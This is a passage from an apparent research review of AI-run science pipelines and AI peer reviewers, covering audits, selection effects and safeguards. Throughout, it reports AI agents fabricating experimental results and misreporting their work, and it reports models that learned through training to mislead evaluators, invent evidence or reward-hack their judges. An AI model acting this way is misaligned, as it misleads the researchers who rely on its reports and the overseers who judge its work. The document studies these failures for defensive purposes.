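The tool's scoring method could also narrow the gap between accepted and rejected papers, because it uses a regression fitted to human scores, and such predictions tend to bunch around the average. But bunching would also narrow the spread of scores within each group, and that spread was nearly as wide as in the human scores (0.59 and 0.75 points, against 0.80 and 0.81). Most of the variation in the Stanford scores therefore has little to do with whether ICLR accepted the paper.

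Missing code can't explain the difference either, since the referees also worked mainly from the manuscripts. A more likely explanation is how the reviewers judged novelty. On their project page, Zhang and colleagues report that the Stanford reviewer searched for related work less effectively than the artifact-aware panel and consistently gave higher marks for novelty. It mainly looked for contradictions within the manuscript and almost never questioned whether results were valid. Both kinds of AI reviewer also treated an openly reported negative result as a strength, which Zhang and colleagues think human referees would not.

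The tool's comments were sometimes more informative than its scores. Zhang and colleagues read every review and labelled it as recommending acceptance or rejection, judging by the overall tone when the review gave no explicit verdict. The tool recommended accepting 76% of the accepted ICLR papers and 52% of the rejected ones, but only 41% of Claude Code's papers, even though these scored higher on average than the rejected ones. Some papers that scored above 6 were not recommended for acceptance, while others that scored around 4.5 were. BadScientist also found that a review's text and score could conflict, and a pipeline that selects by score ignores the text.

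### What was in the files

ResearchArena's paper gives the 5%, 31% and 77% in the table as the rates of mismatch between papers and their files. The breakdown on the project page shows that these rates count only papers whose reported results differ from the output and whose described set-up also differs from the code. Many more papers had at least one of these problems. This was true of all 39 of Kimi Code's papers, 28 of Claude Code's and 5 of Codex's.

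Some of the mismatches were blatant. Kimi Code wrote a paper on adapting image models to new conditions, but its results came from benchmark figures typed into the code, with random variation added to imitate separate runs. Claude Code reported testing compiler passes on 87 benchmark programs, but the files supported only 20. Someone reading the manuscripts would have had no reason to doubt either paper's results. Faulty references were usually less serious, because most of the cited papers existed and the agent had got the authors or venue wrong.

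Codex's low rate came with less evidence. It planned an average of 5.7 experiments per paper, compared with 13.2 for Kimi Code, and often called the result a pilot study. One of its papers tested a single model on a single small dataset. Zhang and colleagues rated 41% of its papers as having too little evidence, so an honest paper could still be weak. More computing power didn't fix this. When Codex repeated the GPU-based fields on faster hardware, its average score from the artifact-aware panel fell from 4.50 to 4.26.

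### How much did access to the code matter?

The artifact-aware scores were lower than the Stanford scores for all three agents, by about 0.4 points for Codex and 0.9 for the other two. The whole drop can't be attributed to the code and logs, because the reviewers also changed. The table shows each reviewer's average score for each agent's papers.

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers |
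|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford reviewer, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Claude Code, with artifacts | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Codex, with artifacts | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Kimi Code, with artifacts | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 |

Kimi Code saw all the files and still gave every agent a higher average than the Stanford reviewer did. If Kimi Code had been the only panelist, scores would have risen under artifact-aware review. Zhang and colleagues didn't have the panel review any human-written papers, so nobody knows what score it would give an ordinary ICLR submission.

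Differences between agents are more informative, since a reviewer's general severity cancels out. The Stanford reviewer scored Claude Code's papers about half a point above Codex's, as did Claude Code and Kimi Code when they had the files. Only Codex reversed the order, scoring its own papers a full point higher. Codex also found the most fabricated results of the three agents, and the researchers confirmed most of the problems that it and Claude Code reported. Kimi Code's checks were the most superficial. Giving a reviewer the files changed little unless the reviewer used them. Codex may have marked Claude Code down for real mismatches or favoured its own work, and these scores can't show which.

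Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested how well an AI auditor could detect flaws in AI-run research when given different amounts of material. With only the final paper, it was right 51% of the time, about as good as guessing if half the cases are flawed. With the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 version of the study with figures of 53.7% and 81.5%. The logs helped most in detecting flaws in how the system made its choices, and the code helped in detecting faulty implementations.

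The flaws appeared in controlled tests of Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. Luo and colleagues invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each example is a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether it is accepted. To catch systems that improperly use the test data, they flipped 20% or 30% of the labels at random. A method that doesn't do this can't be expected to exceed 80% or 70% accuracy, respectively, so a higher score would suggest a leak.

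Neither system peeked at the test data while running its experiments, picked the datasets on which its own method did best, or reported only the most flattering measure. But both sometimes made up their own datasets or used only part of the one provided, without saying so in the papers. Both also used test results in their internal scoring, so an experiment could be chosen because it did well on the data meant for the final, independent check.

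Suppose a system tests ten methods on 1,000 examples, and each method has a true accuracy of 70%. The standard error of each result is about 1.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the best of the ten will score about 72.2% on average, and the paper will report a gain of more than two points that doesn't exist. Every number in the paper will match the output file. The only evidence of the problem will be in the logs, which list the nine other attempts.

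### FARS and its human reviewers

FARS (Fully Automated Research System) had more safeguards than the agents in ResearchArena and cost far more. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, describe the first public run of the system, which comes from the company Analemma. Separate agents handle ideas, planning, experiments and writing, and pass on their work through shared files. A reviewing agent must approve how each task in the structured plan will be carried out before it runs. Before any writing starts, another agent links every central claim to the experiments that support it. In 417 hours, FARS wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in AI for about $186,000, or $1,120 each.

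Tang and colleagues then recruited volunteer reviewers and gave them the code, logs and raw output along with each manuscript. They instructed the reviewers not to mark papers down for being short and to treat a well-tested negative result as a real contribution. The 282 valid reviews covered 140 papers. The average rating was 3.17 on a scale of 0 to 10 in steps of two, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance. No reviewer gave more than a 6, and only two of the 95 papers with at least two reviews averaged 6.

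Zhang and colleagues ran the Stanford reviewer on 102 FARS papers, and it gave them an average score of 5.06, almost two points above the human average. On the ICLR papers, weighted in the same way, it averaged 5.42, very close to the human referees' 5.50. The comparison is rough because the volunteers who scored the FARS papers used a different scale, knew that a machine had written the papers, were told to look for fabrication, and could see the files. Still, the gap is what we would expect if the reviewer's agreement with humans on human-written papers does not carry over to papers from a pipeline.

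Human reviewers also treated integrity concerns very differently from o3. They reported a problem in 47 reviews, covering 39 papers. Only one of those reviews gave the paper a 6, compared with 49 of the 235 reviews that reported no problem. Tang and colleagues take this to mean that integrity problems are concentrated in the weakest papers. The reviewers may also have lowered their ratings because of the problems they found, as reviewers should.

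The volunteers' marks averaged 2.46 out of 4 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. Presentation, the quality a pipeline can most easily improve by rewriting, had the weakest correlation with their overall rating, at 0.45, compared with 0.74 for contribution.

Reviewers flagged integrity problems in 28% of the FARS papers, compared with some mismatch in 72% of Claude Code's papers. FARS's checks may have worked, but the two audits are hard to compare. ResearchArena had pairs of researchers examine every paper using the same criteria, while 45 of the FARS papers had a single volunteer reviewer.

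One FARS paper describes a faster way to run mixture-of-experts models, which send each piece of text to a few specialized parts of the network. Mao (2026), an outsider, couldn't tell from the manuscript where the speedup came from, so for *How Is FARS, The Fully Automated Research System?* he had Claude Sonnet 4.6 go through the released code. According to that analysis, the entire speedup came from defects in the baseline that slowed the older method down, and the new method could lose data. It had to deliver up to 43 tokens to each destination, but its two passes had room for only 32. This is a blogger's AI-assisted reading of a single paper, not a replication. If it is right, the paper's conclusion is wrong even if its timings match the logs exactly.

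### An early audit of The AI Scientist

Beel and colleagues (2025) evaluated The AI Scientist, one of the first full pipelines. According to a summary by Liu and colleagues, coding errors stopped five of twelve proposed experiments, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. The system also labelled established techniques as new, and some papers had unfinished sections or missing figures.

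### Had a judge already shaped these papers?

As far as the systems' developers report, none of the audited papers were optimized against the Stanford reviewer, so its scores for them aren't inflated by repeated revision against it. Most of the systems did use other judges.

| System | What a judge did before the audit |
|---|---|
| BadScientist's writing agent | Nothing. It never saw a review. |
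| ResearchArena's agents | Each agent scored its own idea, experiments and draft, and revised them up to three times if the score was too low. |
| FARS | A model accepted, rejected or sent back proposals. Every accepted proposal became a paper. |
| Agent Laboratory | An AI reviewer's scores guided the edits to the report. |
| The AI Scientist | Models screened ideas and, in the second version, chose among experiments. In the developers' reported runs, the Automated Reviewer's scores didn't change the drafts. |

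The self-reviews in ResearchArena show the risk of using a judge that misses the same problems as the writer. Kimi Code's revisions raised the scores it gave itself by an average of 3.0 points for ideas and 2.2 for experiments, but its papers still had the most mismatches and the least evidence.

None of these studies compared the same pipeline with and without selection by a judge, so they can't show whether optimization made the flaws more common. ResearchArena's published scores allow a small simulation of that selection, because each agent wrote three papers in every field. The table shows how the two scores would have changed if a team had kept only the paper with the highest Stanford score from each set of three, averaging any ties.

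| Agent | Stanford score, all papers | Stanford score, selected | Artifact-aware score, all papers | Artifact-aware score, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 5.89 | 4.59 | 4.82 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 5.52 | 4.51 | about 4.6 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 4.77 | 3.38 | 3.30 |

Selection would have raised the manuscript-only score by about half a point for each agent. It would have raised the artifact-aware score by less than a tenth of a point on average, and 39 sets of three are too few to distinguish that from no gain. The artifact-aware score is also an imperfect measure, since it comes from a panel of AI reviewers that disagree a great deal. But the only agent whose artifact-aware score would have fallen is also the one with the most fabrication.

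Kimi Code's three papers on privacy are the clearest example. Their Stanford scores were 5.3, 5.2 and 4.4, so a team choosing by those scores would have kept the first. But all three artifact-aware reviewers gave that paper a 0, which their guidelines reserve for trivial, wrong or fabricated work. The other two papers averaged 4 each.

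## Can a pipeline favour misleading papers when no part of it intends to mislead?

Choosing among Kimi Code's privacy papers by their manuscript-only scores would have kept the one that every artifact-aware reviewer scored 0. This can happen without any part of the pipeline intending to mislead. A writing model sometimes claims more than its results support by mistake. An AI reviewer sometimes misses the overclaim, and a paper with a bigger claim tends to look better. The selector, which can be a single line of code, keeps the papers with higher scores. As a result, overclaiming is more common among the selected papers than among all the papers the pipeline wrote.

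Suppose a pipeline writes 1,000 drafts, 50 of which overclaim, and the judge passes 60% of those 50 and 30% of the other 950. Then 30 overclaiming papers and 285 sound ones pass, so the share that overclaims rises from 5% to 9.5%. The share rises because the judge rejects 70% of the sound drafts but only 40% of the overclaiming ones. A team that needs 100 papers to submit would get, on average, nine or ten overclaiming papers from this filter and five from a random pick.

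The general rule is easiest to state in odds:

odds after selection = odds before selection × (pass rate of overclaiming drafts / pass rate of the rest)

Here the odds that a draft overclaims rise from 1:19 before judging to 2:19 among the drafts that pass. A second, independent judge with the same pass rates would raise them to 4:19, so 17.4% of the surviving drafts would overclaim. With a single judge that passed only 20% of the overclaiming drafts, the share would fall to 3.4%, so the argument depends on whether overclaiming helps a draft pass. BadScientist suggests that it can, since its AI reviewers accepted papers with invented huge gains about twice as often as real submissions. But that experiment compared fabricated papers with human ones, and the ratio of pass rates within one pipeline's drafts could be quite different.

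Liu and colleagues cite Smaldino and McElreath (2016), who argued that in human science, too, selecting researchers by their publications can spread weaker methods even if nobody deliberately cheats.

### Selection, adaptation and training

A judge can affect a pipeline through selection alone, through comments that the writer reads during a run, or through training. Someone inspecting the pipeline's parts would find different things in each case.

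| How the judge acts | The writer, tested without the judge | Where the bias shows | After removing the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | Overclaims in 5% of drafts, as before | Kept drafts compared with discarded ones | The rate returns to 5% at once |
| Adaptation within a run | Overclaims in 5% of first drafts | Successive drafts read beside the comments | The effect ends with the run, unless the pipeline stores the comments |
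| Training on the score | Overclaims more often than before training | The writer compared with its earlier version | The habit persists |

Under selection alone, every component would pass a casual inspection. The writer is instructed to be accurate, the reviewer makes ordinary mistakes, and the selector sorts numbers. Testing the reviewer on drafts with known overclaims would reveal the 60% and 30% pass rates, but reading a few of its reviews would not. The inspector also needs the discarded drafts to compare with the selected ones. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, only 38% of 24 runnable systems release the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run, so outsiders often can't make this comparison.

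Adaptation to reviewers can be seen within each project, even though the underlying model hasn't changed. For example, a reviewer complains that a contribution seems narrow, and the writer replaces a cautious conclusion with a broader one. Each step looks reasonable on its own.

Training a writer on a judge's judgments moves the judge's bias into the writer. CycleResearcher trained its writer on an AI reviewer's scores. Selection can become training with one added step. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), a study of sales pitches, campaign messages and social media posts, a model wrote two messages, 20 simulated readers chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model only on the winner. If a paper-writing model learned to overclaim exactly as often as the papers that survived its judge, the overclaiming rate in the example would rise from 5% to 9.5%, then 17.4%, then 29.6% after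 three rounds. Actual training would not copy the rate so exactly, and the judge's pass rates would shift as the drafts changed.

### Fabrication without a judge

False results also appear when no judge has rewarded them. ResearchArena's outside reviewers scored papers only after the agents had finished, so the scores weren't used to train or select anything. Zhang and colleagues still report mismatches between the papers and their files, at rates from 5% to 77% depending on the agent. The agents did revise their own work, but spent almost no time on it. Incompetence or haste could explain much of the fabrication. Kimi Code, which had the highest rate, finished in 4.1 hours, compared with 6.8 for Codex and 13.0 for Claude Code. Zhang and colleagues also report that Claude Code occasionally invented results when its experiments failed.

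*SciIntegrity-Bench* (Yang, Liu and Xu, 2026) tests the pressure to finish more directly, using 33 tasks that an agent could not complete honestly, such as analysing a data file with no data in it. The only correct response was to stop and explain the problem. Seven models attempted each task with a basic set of tools, and no reviewer or selector was involved. People then checked the reports and logs against a list prepared for each task.

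Problems appeared in 79 of the 231 runs (34.2%). Of these, 36 involved explicit misconduct (15.6% of all runs) and 43 had unsound work but no misconduct. Kimi 2.5 Pro committed misconduct in 12 of its 33 runs, GPT 5.2 in two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in one. In that run, the file of sensor readings contained only column headings, but Claude reported loading 2,400 rows, gave average vibration and temperature figures, and issued a maintenance schedule for machines that weren't in the file.

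The models did well on rules that data science courses teach, and did not peek at test data or report only the flattering metrics in any run. They failed mostly when data, tools or instructions were missing, which suggests that they had learned specific prohibitions better than they had learned when to stop.

The standard instructions forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure before finishing the report. Yang, Liu and Xu removed those lines and repeated the missing-data tasks, with 63 runs under each set of instructions. Undisclosed fabrication fell from 20.6% to 3.2%, while the share of runs completed with synthetic data barely changed, from 57.1% to 55.6%. The removed lines therefore mostly affected whether the agents disclosed that they had substituted synthetic data. These rates come from tasks designed as traps, with only three per type of misconduct, and the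 researchers labelled the runs themselves without measuring how often they agreed. The paper's claim that every model made up data in all three missing-data tasks also doesn't match its own counts.

*Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It tested models on research decisions under institutional pressure. Under the strongest pressure, they scored between 55.8 and 71.6, which the paper describes as one mistake in every three decisions that bear on integrity.

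These results show that a pipeline can produce false papers without a judge, but not that a judge has no effect. Pressure and incompetence determine how many drafts overclaim, and the judge's selection changes the share among the drafts that pass. If pressure to finish raised the share of drafts that overclaim from 5% to 20%, 33% of those passing the judge in the example would overclaim. The explanations are compatible, and the only dispute is over how much each contributes.

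### Training on approval

The best evidence for the training case comes from outside research pipelines. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) is an early example. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers people rate highly. Those ratings are an imperfect reward, and in this study training on them taught models to persuade evaluators even when the answers were wrong.

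In the same study's control, the model earned reward only for correct answers or for programs that passed every test, and training had fewer side effects. The question-answering model's explanations became unconvincing, so evaluators often marked themselves unsure, and on programming tasks their confidence became better calibrated. The side effects therefore depended on what the reward measured, not just on further training.

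*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect in shopping assistants when a Llama model was trained for immediate user satisfaction. When the assistant had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had that feature 20.9% of the time before training and 84.5% afterwards. When it had information that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate of false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%.

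El and Zou found smaller changes. People preferred a trained Llama model's sales pitches to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%), while the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. Disinformation in a Qwen model's social media posts rose from 1.66% to as much as 4.79%, but Llama's fell from 7.78% to 5.53% under the same method. Training on approval usually increased misleading text in these experiments, but not always.

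In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained models to play the prosecutor in historical London trials, where claims could be checked against a fixed list of evidence. The prosecutor tried to persuade another model, acting as a juror, to convict, and its reward was mainly the change in the juror's stated probability of conviction. With a juror who started at 10%, the smallest prosecutor model raised that probability by 49 percentage points before training and 86 after. It invented about one piece of evidence per trial before training and more than six afterwards. The trained models also fabricated more when selling houses or giving nutrition advice, tasks they had not been trained on.

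Across 8,800 exchanges, Wei and colleagues found that false information and misrepresentation were associated with larger shifts in the juror's belief, but so was logical argument. The reward did not distinguish between these tactics, so training could increase whichever was easiest to find. One weakness is that the same model served as juror and as the auditor that counted fabrications, so the counts depend on that model's interpretation of the evidence.

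The studies closest to AI reviewing train models with a judge that grades answers against a list of criteria, much like a conference review form. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this for medical and scientific questions. Training with a weak judge produced large gains in that judge's scores, which stronger judges did not confirm. Even after training with a strong judge, graders using the criteria preferred the trained model, while graders without them preferred the original model. A better reviewer would probably reduce the problem for a research pipeline, but the pipeline could still exploit anything the review form left out.

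None of these experiments trained a model to write full research papers, and most used small models. The effect could be weaker in papers, because a paper gives the reader more to check than a sales pitch does. But a reviewer that sees only the manuscript usually can't check the results.

### Does the pipeline have a goal?

People disagree about whether to call this behaviour intentional. Liang, Hu and colleagues argue for treating an AI system as an agent whose "effective intent" is the outcome it prioritizes and whose "effective belief" is its internal picture of the world. They estimated belief from the probability the model gave to an answer to a multiple-choice question. After training, the shopping assistant's claims changed much more than its beliefs did, so the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

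On this view, a pipeline that always keeps the higher-scoring paper has high scores as its goal, even if no component represents that goal. This description is useful because it lets us predict that if developers change what the judge rewards, the surviving papers will change to match.

According to Liang, Hu and colleagues, Bergstrom and Ogbunu take the opposing view that AI has no beliefs in any meaningful sense and that any intent belongs to the designers. This view also fits cases where selection alone favours misleading papers, since an auditor would find no deceptive writer. Discussing the pipeline's intent could distract from the developers, who chose the judge and decided to keep only the papers it preferred.

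The model by Liu and colleagues gives a similar account of a whole research community. The community can settle into careful review and exploratory research, or into superficial review and papers written for acceptance. Both states can be stable because an author or referee who changes alone gains little. A community can therefore stay in the worse state even though nobody chose it.

It seems fair to call high scores a pipeline's goal, but "intent to mislead" wrongly predicts that it would keep favouring misleading papers after they stopped scoring well. If a judge that inspected the code began to reject overclaiming drafts, the same selector would start favouring honest papers. A trained writer is harder to classify because its earlier training would lead it to keep overclaiming for a while, whether or not it intended to mislead.

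Evidence is mixed on whether trained writing models recognize their own misleading claims. When Wei and colleagues asked their models whether fabricated claims were true, later versions accepted more of the same false claims than earlier ones, which looks like a loss of ability. But when the instructions listed forbidden tactics, the models correctly identified them in their written reasoning and used them anyway. Further training made the models nearly perfect at recognizing fabrications but did not make their persuasion noticeably more honest. Asking a trained model whether its claims are true could therefore mislead an inspector in either direction.

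### An experiment to separate the explanations

A team could run one pipeline under several conditions and have experts audit each paper against its code and logs, without knowing which condition produced it. The team would have to keep every draft, including discarded ones.

| Explanation | Result that would support it |
|---|---|
| Incompetence | Overclaiming is equally common in every condition and falls only with a more capable model |
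| Pressure to finish | Overclaiming falls when the instructions allow the agent to stop and report failure |
| Selection | Papers the judge picked overclaim more often than papers picked at random from the same batch |
| Adaptation | Revised drafts overclaim more often than first drafts, and more than drafts revised using comments on an unrelated paper |
| Training | A writer trained on the judge's score overclaims more often with no judge present than one trained on correctness |

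The conditions should overlap, because several explanations could be true at once. For example, running each condition with and without the instruction to finish would show whether pressure to finish makes selection worse.

Two recent testbeds suggest how to make the judge's role clearer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plants known biases in a judge and tests whether training exploits them. A research team could make its reviewer lenient toward one kind of overclaim, such as exaggerated generality. If only that kind spread, incompetence would be a poor explanation. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measures the errors of seven checking programs, each deliberately corrupted at a single stage, then trains models against them and compares the results with training on an exact reward. Measuring an AI reviewer's errors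 in advance would let a team predict the effect of selection from the reviewer's pass rates and compare the prediction with the audit.

Most of the work would be auditing papers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of overclaiming papers from 5% to 9.5% at the usual significance level, the team would need to audit about 515 papers in each group. If 20% of drafts contained overclaims and the same judge raised the share to 33%, about 170 per group would be enough. Tasks that tempt an agent to invent results, like those in SciIntegrity-Bench, would therefore require far fewer audits, but the rates measured on them would not apply to ordinary research.

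## Which safeguards keep the score tied to the research?

Auditing 515 papers in each group would be a research project in itself, so a team that runs a pipeline every week needs checks that take less work. The literature on AI reviewers suggests six, each of which removes one kind of error from the score and leaves others in place.

### Giving the judge the code and logs

An artifact-aware judge can compare a paper's claims with the files behind them, so a mismatch can lower the score. In the newer version of Luo and colleagues' audit, the auditor was 53.7% accurate with the paper alone and 81.5% accurate with the files. Suppose 20% of a pipeline's drafts are flawed and the auditor errs equally often on sound and flawed drafts. Then 17.7% of the drafts that pass would be flawed if the auditor had only the paper, compared with 5.4% if it had the files.

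The judge has to use the files, though. In ResearchArena, Kimi Code had full access and still scored papers higher than the manuscript-only reviewer did. Access also gives the pipeline more text to optimize, since code comments and log messages can be written to reassure a judge as easily as an abstract can. The rewriting experiments didn't change the code, so they can't show how much this would raise a score. A program outside the pipeline's control should therefore write the logs. The main drawbacks are that each review takes more reading and every attempt must be stored, even abandoned ones.

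### Re-running the experiments

Re-running the released code replaces reported numbers with measured ones. This catches figures that don't match the paper, and changing the random seed catches results that depended on luck. Re-running doesn't catch invented results typed into the code, as in Kimi Code's paper on image models, because the program would print the same figures again. It also doesn't catch an unfair baseline. If Mao's reading of the FARS paper is right, that paper's false speedup would reappear on every run.

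Testing on fresh data catches more. In the earlier example of a system that reports the best of ten methods, the winner's score would on average fall from 72.2% to its true 70% on new examples. The new test set has to be large. With 1,000 examples, the standard error is 1.4 points, too large to reliably expose a false gain of 2.2 points. Reducing it to half a point takes about 10,000 examples.

Only the finalists need their experiments re-run. Doing this for the best of ten drafts adds roughly a tenth to the cost of the experiments. The evidence for re-running is mostly indirect, because the audits of AI-written papers mainly compared papers with their existing files.

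### A final judge the pipeline has never seen

A pipeline that uses one judge to select or revise papers can use a different judge to score the winners. In the example of ten equally good drafts, the winner's score of 6.2 would fall on average to about 5 if the new judge's errors were unrelated to the first judge's, or to about 5.6 if the two judges shared half their error.

Yang and colleagues had other reviewers score papers that had been revised to raise one reviewer's score. The average gain from the other reviewers was 0.88 points, about 62% of the 1.42-point gain from the original reviewer.

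Changing only the review form removed even less of the gain. The same team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 use two other conferences' guidelines to score papers optimized for ICLR's form.

| Review form | Scale | Average gain | Gain as a share of the scale's range |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR, used for the optimization | 1 to 10 | 1.20 | 13% |
| NeurIPS | 1 to 6 | 0.60 | 12% |
| ICML | 1 to 6 | 0.53 | 11% |

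If a gain disappears with a new judge, that is good evidence that the pipeline exploited the first one. A gain that survives is weaker evidence of quality, because both judges may share the same preference. A final judge costs little to run, but it loses value with use. If developers consult it after every change and keep the changes it scores higher, they are optimizing against it too.

### Panels of judges from several providers

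Averaging several judges cancels the errors they don't share. Baumann and colleagues found that their AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other and only 0.15 with human scores. On those figures, the average of k judges would correlate with the human scores at

0.15√k / √(1 + 0.49(k − 1))

which gives 0.19 for four judges and can never exceed 0.21. The Stanford tool's 0.42 correlation with a human referee would raise the limit to 0.60 if its errors overlapped with other judges' to the same extent. In both cases the first few judges provide most of the benefit.

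AI reviews of the same paper were also more alike than human reviews. Baumann and colleagues compared numerical representations of each review's meaning and wording, and found an average similarity of 0.811 for human reviews and 0.882 for AI reviews. One stock phrase appeared in the Claude reviewer's comments on 21.7% of papers, while the most common human phrases appeared on fewer than 1%. Similar wording doesn't prove that two reviews make the same criticism, but the gap widened when the comparison covered only weaknesses and questions.

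How a panel combines its verdicts also matters. In BadScientist, averaging let two enthusiastic reviewers outweigh a suspicious one. Sending a paper to a person whenever any judge suspects fabrication would preserve the warning but cause many false alarms. Liu and colleagues would not count agents that share a model or training data as independent confirmation. A panel does not correct mistakes that all its judges make, and a pipeline optimized against the whole panel will tend to find them.

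### Human audit of a random sample

To find shared mistakes, people have to look at papers on which every judge agreed. Liu and colleagues propose that a committee of AI agents assemble evidence, and that human volunteers settle disputes and inspect a random sample of apparently uncontroversial cases. The volunteers would receive modest fees, review credits or professional recognition. Nobody has tested this committee, though its parts have precedents.

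An audit sample can be fairly small if the aim is only to detect a common problem. If 5% of a pipeline's papers contained a serious flaw, a random sample of 59 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At half a working day per paper, one expert could check them in about six weeks. Auditors also need the code and logs, which The AI Scientist's workshop referees didn't have.

A random audit estimates how often the judge is wrong and shows developers what to fix. It doesn't correct papers outside the sample, and it deters authors only if a bad result has consequences for them.

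### Reporting how many drafts were discarded

A reader can't interpret the winning draft's score without knowing how many drafts it was chosen from. Suppose the drafts are equally good and the judge's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6 points. On average, the best of 10 would score about 0.9 points too high, and the best of 100 about 1.5. Readers who know the number of drafts and the size of the judge's errors can allow for this. The AI Scientist's developers published the draft counts for their workshop papers, so readers can do so there.

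Selection can also happen at the conference. ICLR reported possible cases of authors submitting slightly different versions of one paper without citing the others, and said it was preparing severe consequences. At the 17% rate from the NeurIPS 2021 experiment, four versions of a rejected paper would have a 53% chance of at least one acceptance if the committees judged them independently.

Reporting the number of drafts takes almost no effort, but it depends on honesty and a clear definition of a draft, since an eight-round revision loop might count as one draft or eight. The count also can't reveal a flaw that every draft shares.

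### Using AI to verify rather than score

In January 2026, You and colleagues proposed a more basic change. They argue that AI should check the evidence for claims and leave a record that others can inspect, instead of imitating human reviews or predicting human scores. Human reviewers are busy and take shortcuts, so a model trained to predict their scores learns the shortcuts too. It can then produce evaluations faster without adding any checking. They add that agreement with a prestigious conference's past decisions is a poor defence of such a model, because those decisions date from a time when fewer claims competed for attention.

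In their model, tools that halved the work of checking a claim would raise the correlation between score and true value from 0.80 to 0.89 in the earlier example of a community with four times as many claims as it can check. In the earlier example of an author dividing effort between research and polish, with the return on polish at 2, the same tools would raise the share spent on research from 25% to 50%. But if pipelines also doubled the number of claims, both figures would return to where they started, so easier checking helps only if checking capacity grows faster than the number of claims.

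The proposal rests on this argument and is untested. It also assumes that the AI's checks are decisive, but a check that a persuasive paper can fool has the same weakness as a score. Someone still has to judge questions that no check can settle, such as whether a result matters.

### The case against automating review before testing it

Baumann and colleagues go further in a May 2026 position paper, arguing that current AI systems should not produce paper reviews at all. They say any automated reviewer must preserve the variety of opinion among referees, and its scores must be hard for authors to raise without improving the science. The similarity of AI reviews counts against the first condition, and the gains from single-pass rewriting count against the second. Even if a system met both, they argue, the community would still have to settle who is accountable for a bad review and how to show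 that automation improves decisions.

They also compared human and AI scores on 8,015 ICLR 2026 papers that had at least one review of each kind, using a detector to identify the AI reviews. The average human score ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 82% of the time, compared with 71% for the average AI score. Part of the gap may exist because most of these papers probably had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of more scores is less noisy.

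Defenders of AI review reply that human review is already overloaded and inconsistent. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AAAI's initial submissions roughly doubled in a year to more than 30,000, and its committee nearly tripled to over 28,000 people. In an experiment that Kim and colleagues cite, only one of 79 human reviews caught a deliberately inserted flaw, while GPT-4 could find some such flaws. Human evaluators also respond to presentation. At NeurIPS 2022, they gave higher marks to reviews that researchers had lengthened without adding useful information.

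The reply supports giving referees help more strongly than it supports letting an AI score decide. An author can't rehearse against the particular people who will review a paper, but can query an AI reviewer hundreds of times in private before submitting. A human panel's inconsistency is therefore harder to exploit than an AI reviewer's consistent scoring patterns. No human panel is available for a pipeline with a thousand drafts, so the practical question there is how often to check the AI reviewer against people.

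### A game between authors and reviewers

Better reviewing also depends on what authors submit, and Liu and colleagues connect the two in a game-theoretic model. Authors choose between acceptance-oriented research, planned around what reviewers are likely to reward, and exploratory research, whose reception is less certain. Reviewers choose between quick (proxy) and careful assessment. People and AI systems can follow any of these strategies.

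Let x be the share of authors doing acceptance-oriented research and y the share of assessments that are quick. An author's extra payoff from acceptance-oriented research is α + βy, where α applies when all review is careful and β measures how much quick review helps. A reviewer's extra payoff from quick assessment is γ + κx, where κ reflects the extra workload that acceptance-oriented authors create. Each payoff changes sign at a threshold:

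y* = −α/β

x* = −γ/κ

In the model's numerical example, an acceptance is worth 1 to the author. An acceptance-oriented project costs 0.1 and an exploratory one 0.2. Careful reviewers accept 45% of acceptance-oriented papers and 65% of exploratory ones, while quick reviewers accept 65% and 45%. If all review is careful, the payoffs are 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35 and 0.65 − 0.2 = 0.45, so α = −0.1. If all review is quick, the payoffs are 0.55 and 0.25, a difference of 0.3, so β = 0.4 and y* = 0.25. For reviewers, the example sets γ = −0.2 and κ = 0.4, so x* = 0.5.

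Acceptance-oriented research is therefore the better strategy once more than a quarter of assessments are quick, and quick assessment is the better strategy once more than half of authors are acceptance-oriented. The two shares increase each other until everyone has switched if both are above their thresholds, and reduce each other if both are below. If only one is above, the outcome depends on the starting shares and on which group adapts faster.

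Publication counts wouldn't reveal the difference, because the acceptance rate is 65% at both extremes. If an accepted acceptance-oriented paper has 0.6 times the scientific value of an exploratory one, total value falls by 40%, but if it has 1.2 times the value, the total rises. The loss therefore comes from the assumed relative value of the papers, not from the game itself.

Two permanent policies can break the cycle in this example. An institution could pay for careful review of more than 1 − y*, or 75%, of papers, which would keep the share reviewed quickly below the authors' threshold. It could also reward each careful review with more than γ + κ = 0.2, which would make careful reviewing worthwhile even when every author is acceptance-oriented.

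Temporary support can also have a lasting effect, because it only has to move the community to a state that sustains itself. When the model started with 80% acceptance-oriented authors and 80% quick assessment, a reward of 0.3 worked if it lasted 43 units of model time. By then, enough reviewers were careful to make exploration worthwhile, and enough authors were exploring to keep careful review worthwhile without the reward. When the reward ended earlier, both groups drifted back.

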